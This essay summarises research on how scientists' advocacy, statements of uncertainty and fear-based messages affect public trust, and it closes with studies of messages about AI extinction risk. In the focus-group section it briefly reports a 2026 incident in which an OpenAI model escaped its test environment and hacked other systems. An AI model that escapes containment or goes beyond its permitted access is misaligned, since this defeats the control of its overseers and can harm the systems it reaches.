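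In most of these experiments, researchers write several versions of a short text, show each participant one at random, and ask how competent, honest or trustworthy the scientist seems. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the text. Causes are harder to separate in histories like those of Pauling and Sagan. But the experiments mostly measure how people react to a few sentences from a scientist they don't know, a few minutes after reading them.

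### Recommending a policy

The best-known test of advocacy used an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read his biography and one of six versions of a Facebook post, as a co-author describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. In four versions he reported a new finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, or called for action in general. In the other two he recommended a specific measure, either cutting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones.

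ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of Dr Wilson and his colleagues. Only the call for nuclear power stations reduced his credibility. His proposal about coal was just as specific, so specificity can't have been the problem. Perhaps many people otherwise inclined to side with a climate scientist disliked nuclear power. With only about 200 readers for each post, the study could also have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The article also reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked.

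Some of the same researchers then varied both the danger and the remedy. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either described only the danger or also proposed a law. Most people would accept some of the proposed laws, but many would resist others. Readers rated his credibility on an eight-point scale. The table shows how much each proposal changed his rating, using the figures in Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019). An asterisk marks a difference too large to put down to chance.

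| Danger | Widely accepted remedy | Change | Disputed remedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about washing hands | +0.22 | Compulsory flu shots | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal building | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30* | Compulsory measures | −0.01 |

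Proposing a policy was therefore more likely to help Dr Wilson's credibility than to hurt it. His credibility clearly fell only when he proposed compulsory flu shots, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Limits on coastal building also restrict people's freedom, but few people own land by the sea, while everyone would have to get the flu shot.

Beall and colleagues also asked readers what they thought Dr Wilson's motives were. When he proposed compulsory flu shots, readers were less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to think he was promoting his political views. Readers saw every proposal as an attempt to persuade them, but those who thought he wanted to persuade people did not find him less credible on any of the four topics. Readers objected more to self-promotion. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so readers may have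 attributed better motives to a scientist they already liked.

Trust also depends on what people expect scientists to do. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message raised trust among people who had been led to believe that climate scientists try to persuade, but lowered it among people who thought scientists only try to inform. This supports Pielke's advice to advocate openly or not at all.

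The most recent test, from the Netherlands, used a much less contentious subject. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 adults one of two texts about replacing garden paving with plants. An invented professor kept to the facts in one text, and in the other he urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned about society. But readers of his text were no more likely to feel called to change their gardens, and people who were less worried about climate change tended to trust him slightly less than the neutral professor.

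The detail about the professor's own garden may have helped as much as the advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research by Shahzeen Attari and others, who found that people trust a climate scientist much less after learning that the scientist uses a lot of energy at home. The biologists who signed the Berg letter also acted on their own warning when they stopped their experiments in 1974.

Surveys suggest many people want scientists to speak up. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany, according to Scientific American. Van Sebille and colleagues report that 74 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. In 2025 Cologna and a much larger team published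 a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries. In almost all of those countries, most people wanted scientists to be involved in making policy.

Other surveys have found less enthusiasm. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which only 51 per cent of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Among Democrats, 67 per cent wanted this, compared with 35 per cent of Republicans. People may also approve of advocacy in general because they imagine scientists advocating things they already support.

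### Party politics and protest

Scientists lose more credibility when they reveal which political side they are on. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a position on at least one of five divisive issues between 2016 and 2022. Only 7 per cent of other American users had done so. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts modelled on real ones. They compared each profile with that of a politically neutral scientist:

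| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results on average, but the results differed by party. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones and Republican scientists less, while Republicans preferred scientists who leaned moderately towards their own party. The profiles contained only a few facts about each academic, so politics probably stood out more than it would in real life.

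Alabrese and colleagues also cite an experiment by Floyd Zhang (2023) on the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang told a random selection of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about covid vaccines, and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

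Protest falls somewhere between recommending a policy and backing a party. Thürmer and colleagues describe a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved, while conservatives' worsened.

In two experiments, Thürmer and colleagues asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, one an activist and the other not. The 491 people in the first study thought a scientist who attended rallies was slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public talks, but no less persuasive. The 636 people in the second also thought a scientist arrested for trying to block a railway was less competent and more hypocritical, and they trusted the scientist's whole field less. Thürmer and colleagues call these negative effects "small but reliable".

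However, the texts differed in more than whether the scientist protested. In the first study, the activist said there was no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". In the second, the scientist who did not protest organised lectures and patiently answered everyone's questions. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore be because participants disliked openly biased research or liked helpful teachers.

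An earlier experiment that Thürmer and colleagues cite compared scientists who joined protests against oil drilling with scientists who only endorsed them. Joining did not make the scientists less credible, but neither joining nor endorsing did much to increase support for climate policies. College students in another study worried more about climate change after reading about an arrested scientist and did not think less of the scientist. The students were mostly left-leaning and already favoured environmental action.

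These results are reasonably consistent. People mostly tolerate a scientist who calls for action, and may like the scientist better for suggesting something useful. They react badly when the remedy threatens something they value or when the scientist seems to belong to the other political side. Dr Wilson could call for cuts in coal emissions with little loss of credibility, but Trump supporters reacted badly when *Nature* asked them to accept that their candidate was the wrong one.

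A scientist may not be able to avoid sounding partisan on a subject that already divides the parties. Alabrese and colleagues found that economists lost credibility with Republicans merely by sharing research that conflicted with Republican views on a politically charged topic. So a scientist who warns of a danger before the parties have taken positions on it probably has more freedom to recommend a remedy than one who warns afterward.

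### From a single post to a long campaign

We can learn little from these experiments about what happens to a scientist who campaigns for years. Dr Wilson had no history, enemies or failed predictions. Nobody replied to his article, as Beall and colleagues acknowledge, whereas Rowland and Pauling had determined opponents. A hundred mildly irritating posts could also give a scientist a bad reputation, even if one post does no measurable harm.

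The experiments also measure the reactions of the public, whereas officials and fellow scientists did much of the damage to Oppenheimer, Rowland and Sagan. A scientist could keep the public's trust and still lose a job, a grant or influence with a minister.

### Ranges and hedges

Some caveats are short enough to fit even in Schneider's twenty-second television spot. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested different wordings in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read that the number could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants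 read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

Readers noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but the verbal hedge reduced trust far more. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and some of the same colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in twelve countries during the first months of the covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also read that the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent, and others read a verbal hedge. The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

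| | Van der Bles and colleagues | Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range: trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Hedge: trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Range: trust in the source | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Hedge: trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The larger study found the same pattern, but the hedge did much less harm. People should trust an uncertain number a little less, so a small loss of trust in the number is reasonable. For a scientist giving a warning, trust in the source matters more, because they will want people to listen next time.

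Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding that the 3.9 per cent rate could be "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not reduce trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. In another of their experiments, people who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less, but they reacted to a range the same way as everyone else. Calling a number "estimated" did not reduce trust either, but only because readers did not take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

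Most of those numbers described the present, but catastrophe warnings are about the future. Kerr and colleagues showed another 2,309 people in Britain figures for daily covid deaths in either the past week or the coming one. People considered the forecast more uncertain, but adding a range did not lower their trust in either figure. However, the forecast covered only a week, and Kerr and colleagues cite an American study in which giving future covid deaths as a range did reduce people's trust in scientists.

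An average effect close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which giving a range made officials seem honest or competent to 25–49 per cent of people, and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20 per cent.

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on long-range forecasts. The researchers showed 1,174 Americans a forecast that global warming would raise the sea by about 4 feet over the next hundred years. Some participants also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. High trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common in that group than among those who read only the single figure, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty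 in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Giving the worst case without the best case, as people who warn of catastrophe often do, did not have this effect.

Howe and colleagues also told half of the participants that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the benefit, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single figure. Howe concluded that admitting uncertainty helps scientists when the uncertainty has limits and hurts them when it doesn't. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the sentence about storms also made the forecast more frightening and suggested that things could only get worse, and some readers may have reacted to that.

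### One forecast in four versions

The National Academy of Sciences' 1976 forecast of ozone loss shows what these findings mean for a real warning. The Academy's central estimate was 7.5 per cent, and it thought the true figure could lie between 2 and 20 per cent. A scientist could have put that to the public in four ways, though the last would have misrepresented a panel that agreed on its range:

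1. A point: "If the world keeps releasing CFCs at today's rate, it will eventually lose 7.5 per cent of its ozone."
2. A range: "It will eventually lose about 7.5 per cent of its ozone, but the loss could be as little as 2 per cent or as much as 20."
3. A hedge: "It will eventually lose about 7.5 per cent of its ozone. There is some uncertainty about this figure, and it could be higher or lower."
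4. A conflict: "Some scientists expect the world to lose 2 per cent of its ozone, but others expect it to lose 20."

A point estimate alone would probably have been well received on the day of publication. But the Academy revised its estimate three times, starting in 1979, and a newspaper could fairly have said that the scientists had been wrong three times. All three later estimates fell within the range of 2 to 20 per cent, so a scientist who had given that range could have presented them as refinements.

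In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), participants read an announcement about how well a covid vaccine worked. It gave either a confident single figure or a range with an explanation of the uncertainty. Participants then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Trust fell in both groups, but less among people who had read about the uncertainty at the start. The researchers tested the range and the explanation together, so the explanation may have protected trust as much as the range did.

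Giving the range would slightly reduce people's trust in the figure of 7.5 per cent, perhaps by a seventh of a standard deviation, and would barely affect their trust in the scientists. Trust in the scientists might even rise, as it did with the sea-level forecast, provided they gave the reassuring end of the range as well as the alarming one. But the top of this range is ten times the bottom, which makes it wider than the ranges in most experiments. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference. However, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites other studies in which people preferred narrow ranges to wide ones, so a very wide range may reduce trust more than the averages suggest.

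Scientists who have a range but offer a hedge instead, to keep things simple, would probably lose more trust than if they gave the range, and they would tell readers less. From a hedge, readers learn to doubt the figure but not by how much, so they can't tell a forecast that might be off by a tenth from one that might be off tenfold.

People are likely to react very differently to a stated range of 2 to 20 per cent than to experts whose estimates conflict across that same range. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments and separated four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, numerical error, disagreement among experts, and the general point that science is never final. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments about disagreement, none of which found a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities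 had either positive effects or none.

A later analysis makes the contrast less sharp. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Expert disagreement and numerical uncertainty had no clear effect on credibility, but they made attitudes towards the subject slightly worse, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively. The last figure is weak evidence against giving ranges, though it seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice on numbers, because it comes from only three results and Guo and colleagues counted verbal hedges as numerical uncertainty.

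These averages don't show exactly how much worse a conflict is than a hedge, because the studies measured different things. Some asked about trust in a number, and others asked about attitudes to a technology or a policy. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found that researchers had used 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. The order of the four versions is better established than the size of the differences between them, but even the order depends on whether anyone will later revise the forecast.

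### Why open disagreement is the hardest to convey

When scientists give a range, they show people that they agree on how much they know. When experts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and most people can't tell which. According to the review that describes the older studies of ranges, people find a source less credible when experts conflict than when they agree that the answer is uncertain.

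Disagreement also seems to damage trust in scientists more than a change of mind does. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which people read conflicting claims about whether red meat causes cancer. Their trust in scientists fell more when researchers or findings contradicted each other than when one source changed its advice. A body like the Academy may therefore lose less trust by publicly revising its own forecast than scientists lose when their colleagues go on television to deny that there is a problem.

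Expert disagreement weakens a warning more than it weakens most scientific claims, because heeding a warning means giving something up. When experts disagree about whether a product is dangerous, everyone who makes or enjoys it has a reason to believe the reassuring answer, whereas nobody has much reason to prefer either answer about the age of a fossil. Opponents can therefore undermine a warning without refuting it, by finding a few qualified people who reject it, as the fossil fuel industry did with global warming.

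Better wording can replace a vague hedge with a range, but it can't remove a disagreement. It can sometimes show that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pauling and Teller started from nearly the same estimate of deaths from fallout, but the public mostly saw them quarrel. If they had first announced how close their estimates were, people could have seen that they mostly disagreed about whether nuclear tests were worth those deaths.

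Gretton and Mastroianni mention two other approaches that may help. In a Canadian experiment, people read that experts disagreed about a fictitious microorganism in tap water. They trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. In another study, experts lost less credibility over inconsistent covid guidance when people had been told in advance that scientific advice changes as evidence improves. Each effect comes from a single study, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how people react when scientists admit uncertainty repeatedly.

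Presenting a united front is riskier. In a study that Gretton and Mastroianni cite, stronger agreement among experts increased support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because it looked like collusion. Experts may also only appear to agree, as President Ford's advisers did on swine flu. Giving him the range of their private estimates would have been more honest than unanimity and easier to act on than a public argument.

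A shared range works when experts disagree about the size of a danger and each accepts that the others could be right. It works much less well when some of them think there is no danger, as some AI researchers do about extinction. Saying that the risk is "between zero and 20 per cent" would give a single estimate that neither side holds.

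## Do messages about human extinction move people or make them turn away?

In experiments so far, warning people that AI could cause human extinction has usually made them more worried about AI and has seldom backfired. Persuading them to rank the danger above their other worries, or to do something about it, seems to be much harder. These results matter to scientists who believe AI could kill everyone and have to decide how plainly to say so, because many of them fear that talk of extinction will make people stop listening or give up.

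### What fear does in general

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change minds or behaviour. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think that frightening people makes them defensive, while supporters think it improves their attitudes and behaviour.

The evidence mostly favours the supporters. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups, about 27,000 people in total. On average, people who saw the more frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended, which would put a typical one of them ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

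The effect was about twice as large when the message also included an efficacy statement, which tells people that a remedy exists, works and can be carried out (0.43 standard deviations with the statement, 0.21 without). Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without such a statement still had a benefit, though a smaller one, whereas some theories predict that they will backfire.

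Messages with and without a remedy might also have differed in other ways. But one 1966 experiment in the collection varied efficacy directly, with about 240 people at each level. The effect of fear on behaviour was 0.36 at low efficacy, 0.52 at medium and 1.71 at high.

Raising fear from moderate to high made no measurable difference, although only 21 comparisons tested this. Messages that stressed a danger's severity but not the reader's own risk did not reliably change behaviour. An extinction warning already describes the most severe outcome possible, so making it more frightening may achieve little.

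About four-fifths of the experiments concerned health, where the remedy may be a single visit to a doctor, whereas an ordinary person can't negotiate a treaty on AI. Even in health, attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

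Some messages can fail even when the average effect is positive. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, who showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

### Frightening people about the climate

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the warning. In their first experiment, students read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

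In the second experiment, the researchers primed some people to see the world as just and others to see it as unjust. The first group were 29 per cent more sceptical about global warming and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their carbon footprints, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

The first experiment is weaker evidence against frightening messages than it seems. The dire article was more frightening, but it also offered no solution, which may be why it did worse. That would fit what Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

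Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a far larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change, including a "doom and gloom" message about its consequences. The message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. But it seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

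The doom message also seemed to reduce effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page completed. People who saw the doom message completed fewer pages than a control group that read a passage of literature.

Participants may have run out of time or patience, because the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest. Fear can't be the whole explanation, since people who did a much gentler exercise, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, also planted fewer trees, even though they supported climate policy more than any other group. A later comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, identified some strategies that did motivate people to act, though telling them their carbon footprint was not one of them.

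### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised made a version of this argument, and other critics add that talk of distant dangers benefits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this worry the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested it in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their predictions in advance.

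Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated whether AI could cause particular dangers and benefits, how likely each was within ten years and how much each would matter.

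The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

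This is good evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that reading about one danger makes people care less about another. But participants could give high ratings to as many dangers as they liked, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Critics also worry about where money and political effort go, which ratings of headlines don't measure.

### Why extinction came last in a test of messages

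*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) studied which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously but think campaigns should start from everyday worries, so they had an interest in results that supported this approach.

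In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is overstated. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

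This method also can't show that extinction messages fail. Because people had to choose, one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved them. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no messages, and they did not check whether anyone later signed anything or contacted anyone. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its score. Mental health, for example, scored poorly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist.

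Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic. Finally, people pay more attention to information they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

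The idea that mentioning death makes people turn away fits the evidence poorly. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of terror management theory and found no support for them. Messages that mentioned death were not significantly less effective. In the AI test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both involve mass death. When focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

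Personal relevance is a better explanation, since most people have a job or know a child. Similarly, in a 1965 experiment in Tannenbaum's collection, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive while a threat to the nation had almost no effect, though fewer than 30 men took part in each comparison. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their explanation from research on other subjects. Their respondents may instead have found extinction hard to believe, or doubted that a petition could prevent it.

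The researchers recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Public concern about nuclear weapons faded in a similar way after the 1963 test ban dealt with fallout.

### Fear compared with hope

An Oxford master's student compared frightening and hopeful messages about AI in a study funded by Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risk. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

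The frightening article raised readers' estimates of extinction risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and the hopeful one had the largest effect, although the differences between the three could be due to chance.

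The hopeful article seems to have increased support for a regulator partly because its readers had more confidence that regulation would work. This again suggests that efficacy matters, at least when a message asks people to support an institution. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one. But the student wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student also made many comparisons without firm predictions.

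Stories about AI can raise concern too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story increased readers' concern about AI risks, and stories about identifiable victims increased it more than stories about statistics.

### "It's not nuclear war bad"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More Americans agreed with it than disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, surveyed 1,101 Americans and sorted the reasons that 342 of them gave for disagreeing.

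| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many people objected to comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. Among younger people, 43 per cent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of older people.

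The comparison shows readers how serious the signatories think the danger is, but it also encourages them to rank that danger against ones they already fear. Some readers may take "alongside" to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, and others only that it belongs on the same list. Rethink Priorities did not test a version without the comparison, so nobody knows whether it reduced support for the statement.

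The organisation points out that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. People who rejected the statement didn't always oppose precautions. One person who doubted that AI could cause extinction still wanted people to use it carefully and monitor it.

Surprisingly few people mentioned science fiction, even though those who warn about AI often worry about sounding like a film. More people wanted to know why they should worry now. Many seemed to think that nobody needed to prepare for extinction from AI if AI could not yet cause it. An AI warning needs a reason for acting early, such as the ozone warning had because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long.

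### A willing audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who had chosen to hear about extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

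The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times.

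People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that group is too small to support any conclusion about experts.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later. The event could do little to raise support for the 2023 statement, since 93 per cent already agreed with it when they arrived and 96 per cent did when they left. The results suggest that a talk about extinction doesn't repel people who are willing to attend one, but most of the public would never go.

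### Company leaders and a real incident

In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested longer arguments on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants.

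The July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. An insider warning can fail if the audience distrusts the insiders. In a five-country survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did.

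In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made a danger that people had dismissed as fearmongering seem plausible.

The incident may well have been what persuaded people, but the consultancy changed other parts of the script too. In the August version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't accept about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. No group heard a script with only one of these changes, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

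Another result from July, which may matter more for policy, is that participants supported six specific measures, including government safety tests and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, and some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself. These are doubts about whether regulation would work, which more frightening messages would not address.

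### Raising concern, changing priorities and prompting action

These tests seem to contradict one another. Extinction messages raised concern in some and came last in another. But the researchers measured different things:

| Test | Who ran it | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | University researchers | Concern | Extinction headlines raised it slightly |
| Oxford experiment | Student with a grant from a fund for existential risk | Concern and support for policy | A frightening article raised both |
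| Kestin and Soares | The moderator and the speaker | Concern and priority | Concern rose, and priority was already high |
| Rethink Priorities | Research organisation | Reasons for rejecting AI extinction as a priority | Other problems came first |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Campaigners and policy researchers | Which message would best prompt action | Extinction came last of six themes |
| Engagious | Consultancy, client not named | Reactions to a script and its policies | A real incident persuaded, and the policies were popular anyway |

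Suppose a headline raises someone's concern about extinction from AI from 3 to 5 out of 10, while their concern about losing their job stays at 8. Hoes and Gilardi would correctly find that the headline raised concern about extinction without distracting the reader from job loss. If Trippenbach and colleagues asked the same person to choose between a message about extinction and one about jobs, the person would probably choose the one about jobs, and that result would also be correct.

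Getting people to act is harder than making them concerned or changing their priorities, because action takes effort and people want to know it will achieve something. Vlasceanu and colleagues found the same gap when their doom message made people more willing to share a post but not to plant trees. There is almost no evidence on whether warnings about AI lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on ratings of risks and benefits. The other tests relied on what people said they believed, wanted or would do.

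People can also support a policy without accepting the warning behind it, as the July focus groups did, so a low rating for extinction is less of an obstacle to safety rules than it appears. It could be a greater obstacle to a pause or a ban, which would require people to give up more. In the Oxford experiment, fear was what moved people towards a pause.

A campaigner could reasonably use different messages for different purposes. Someone who wants the public to know that experts fear extinction has to mention extinction, and the evidence suggests this will do little harm. A campaigner trying to get a particular law passed may do better to begin with a harm people recognise and explain how the law would help. That approach becomes misleading if the campaigner hides the fear of extinction behind their support for the law, and Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy would then apply.

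### Results that may already be out of date

All of these tests predate a public resignation in September 2026 that brought new attention to AI risk. The findings about what people consider urgent are the most likely to be out of date. Rethink Priorities collected its objections in 2023, including one person's argument that AI was no danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern in 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked their themes nine months before the July 2026 incident, so extinction might no longer come last.

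The findings about efficacy will probably hold up longer than the August focus group results, because they come from decades of research on many kinds of danger. The focus groups' success may be harder to repeat because most participants were hearing about the incident for the first time. A campaign that uses it now will reach many people who already know about it and have made up their minds.

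## How have AI extinction warnings been received since 2023?

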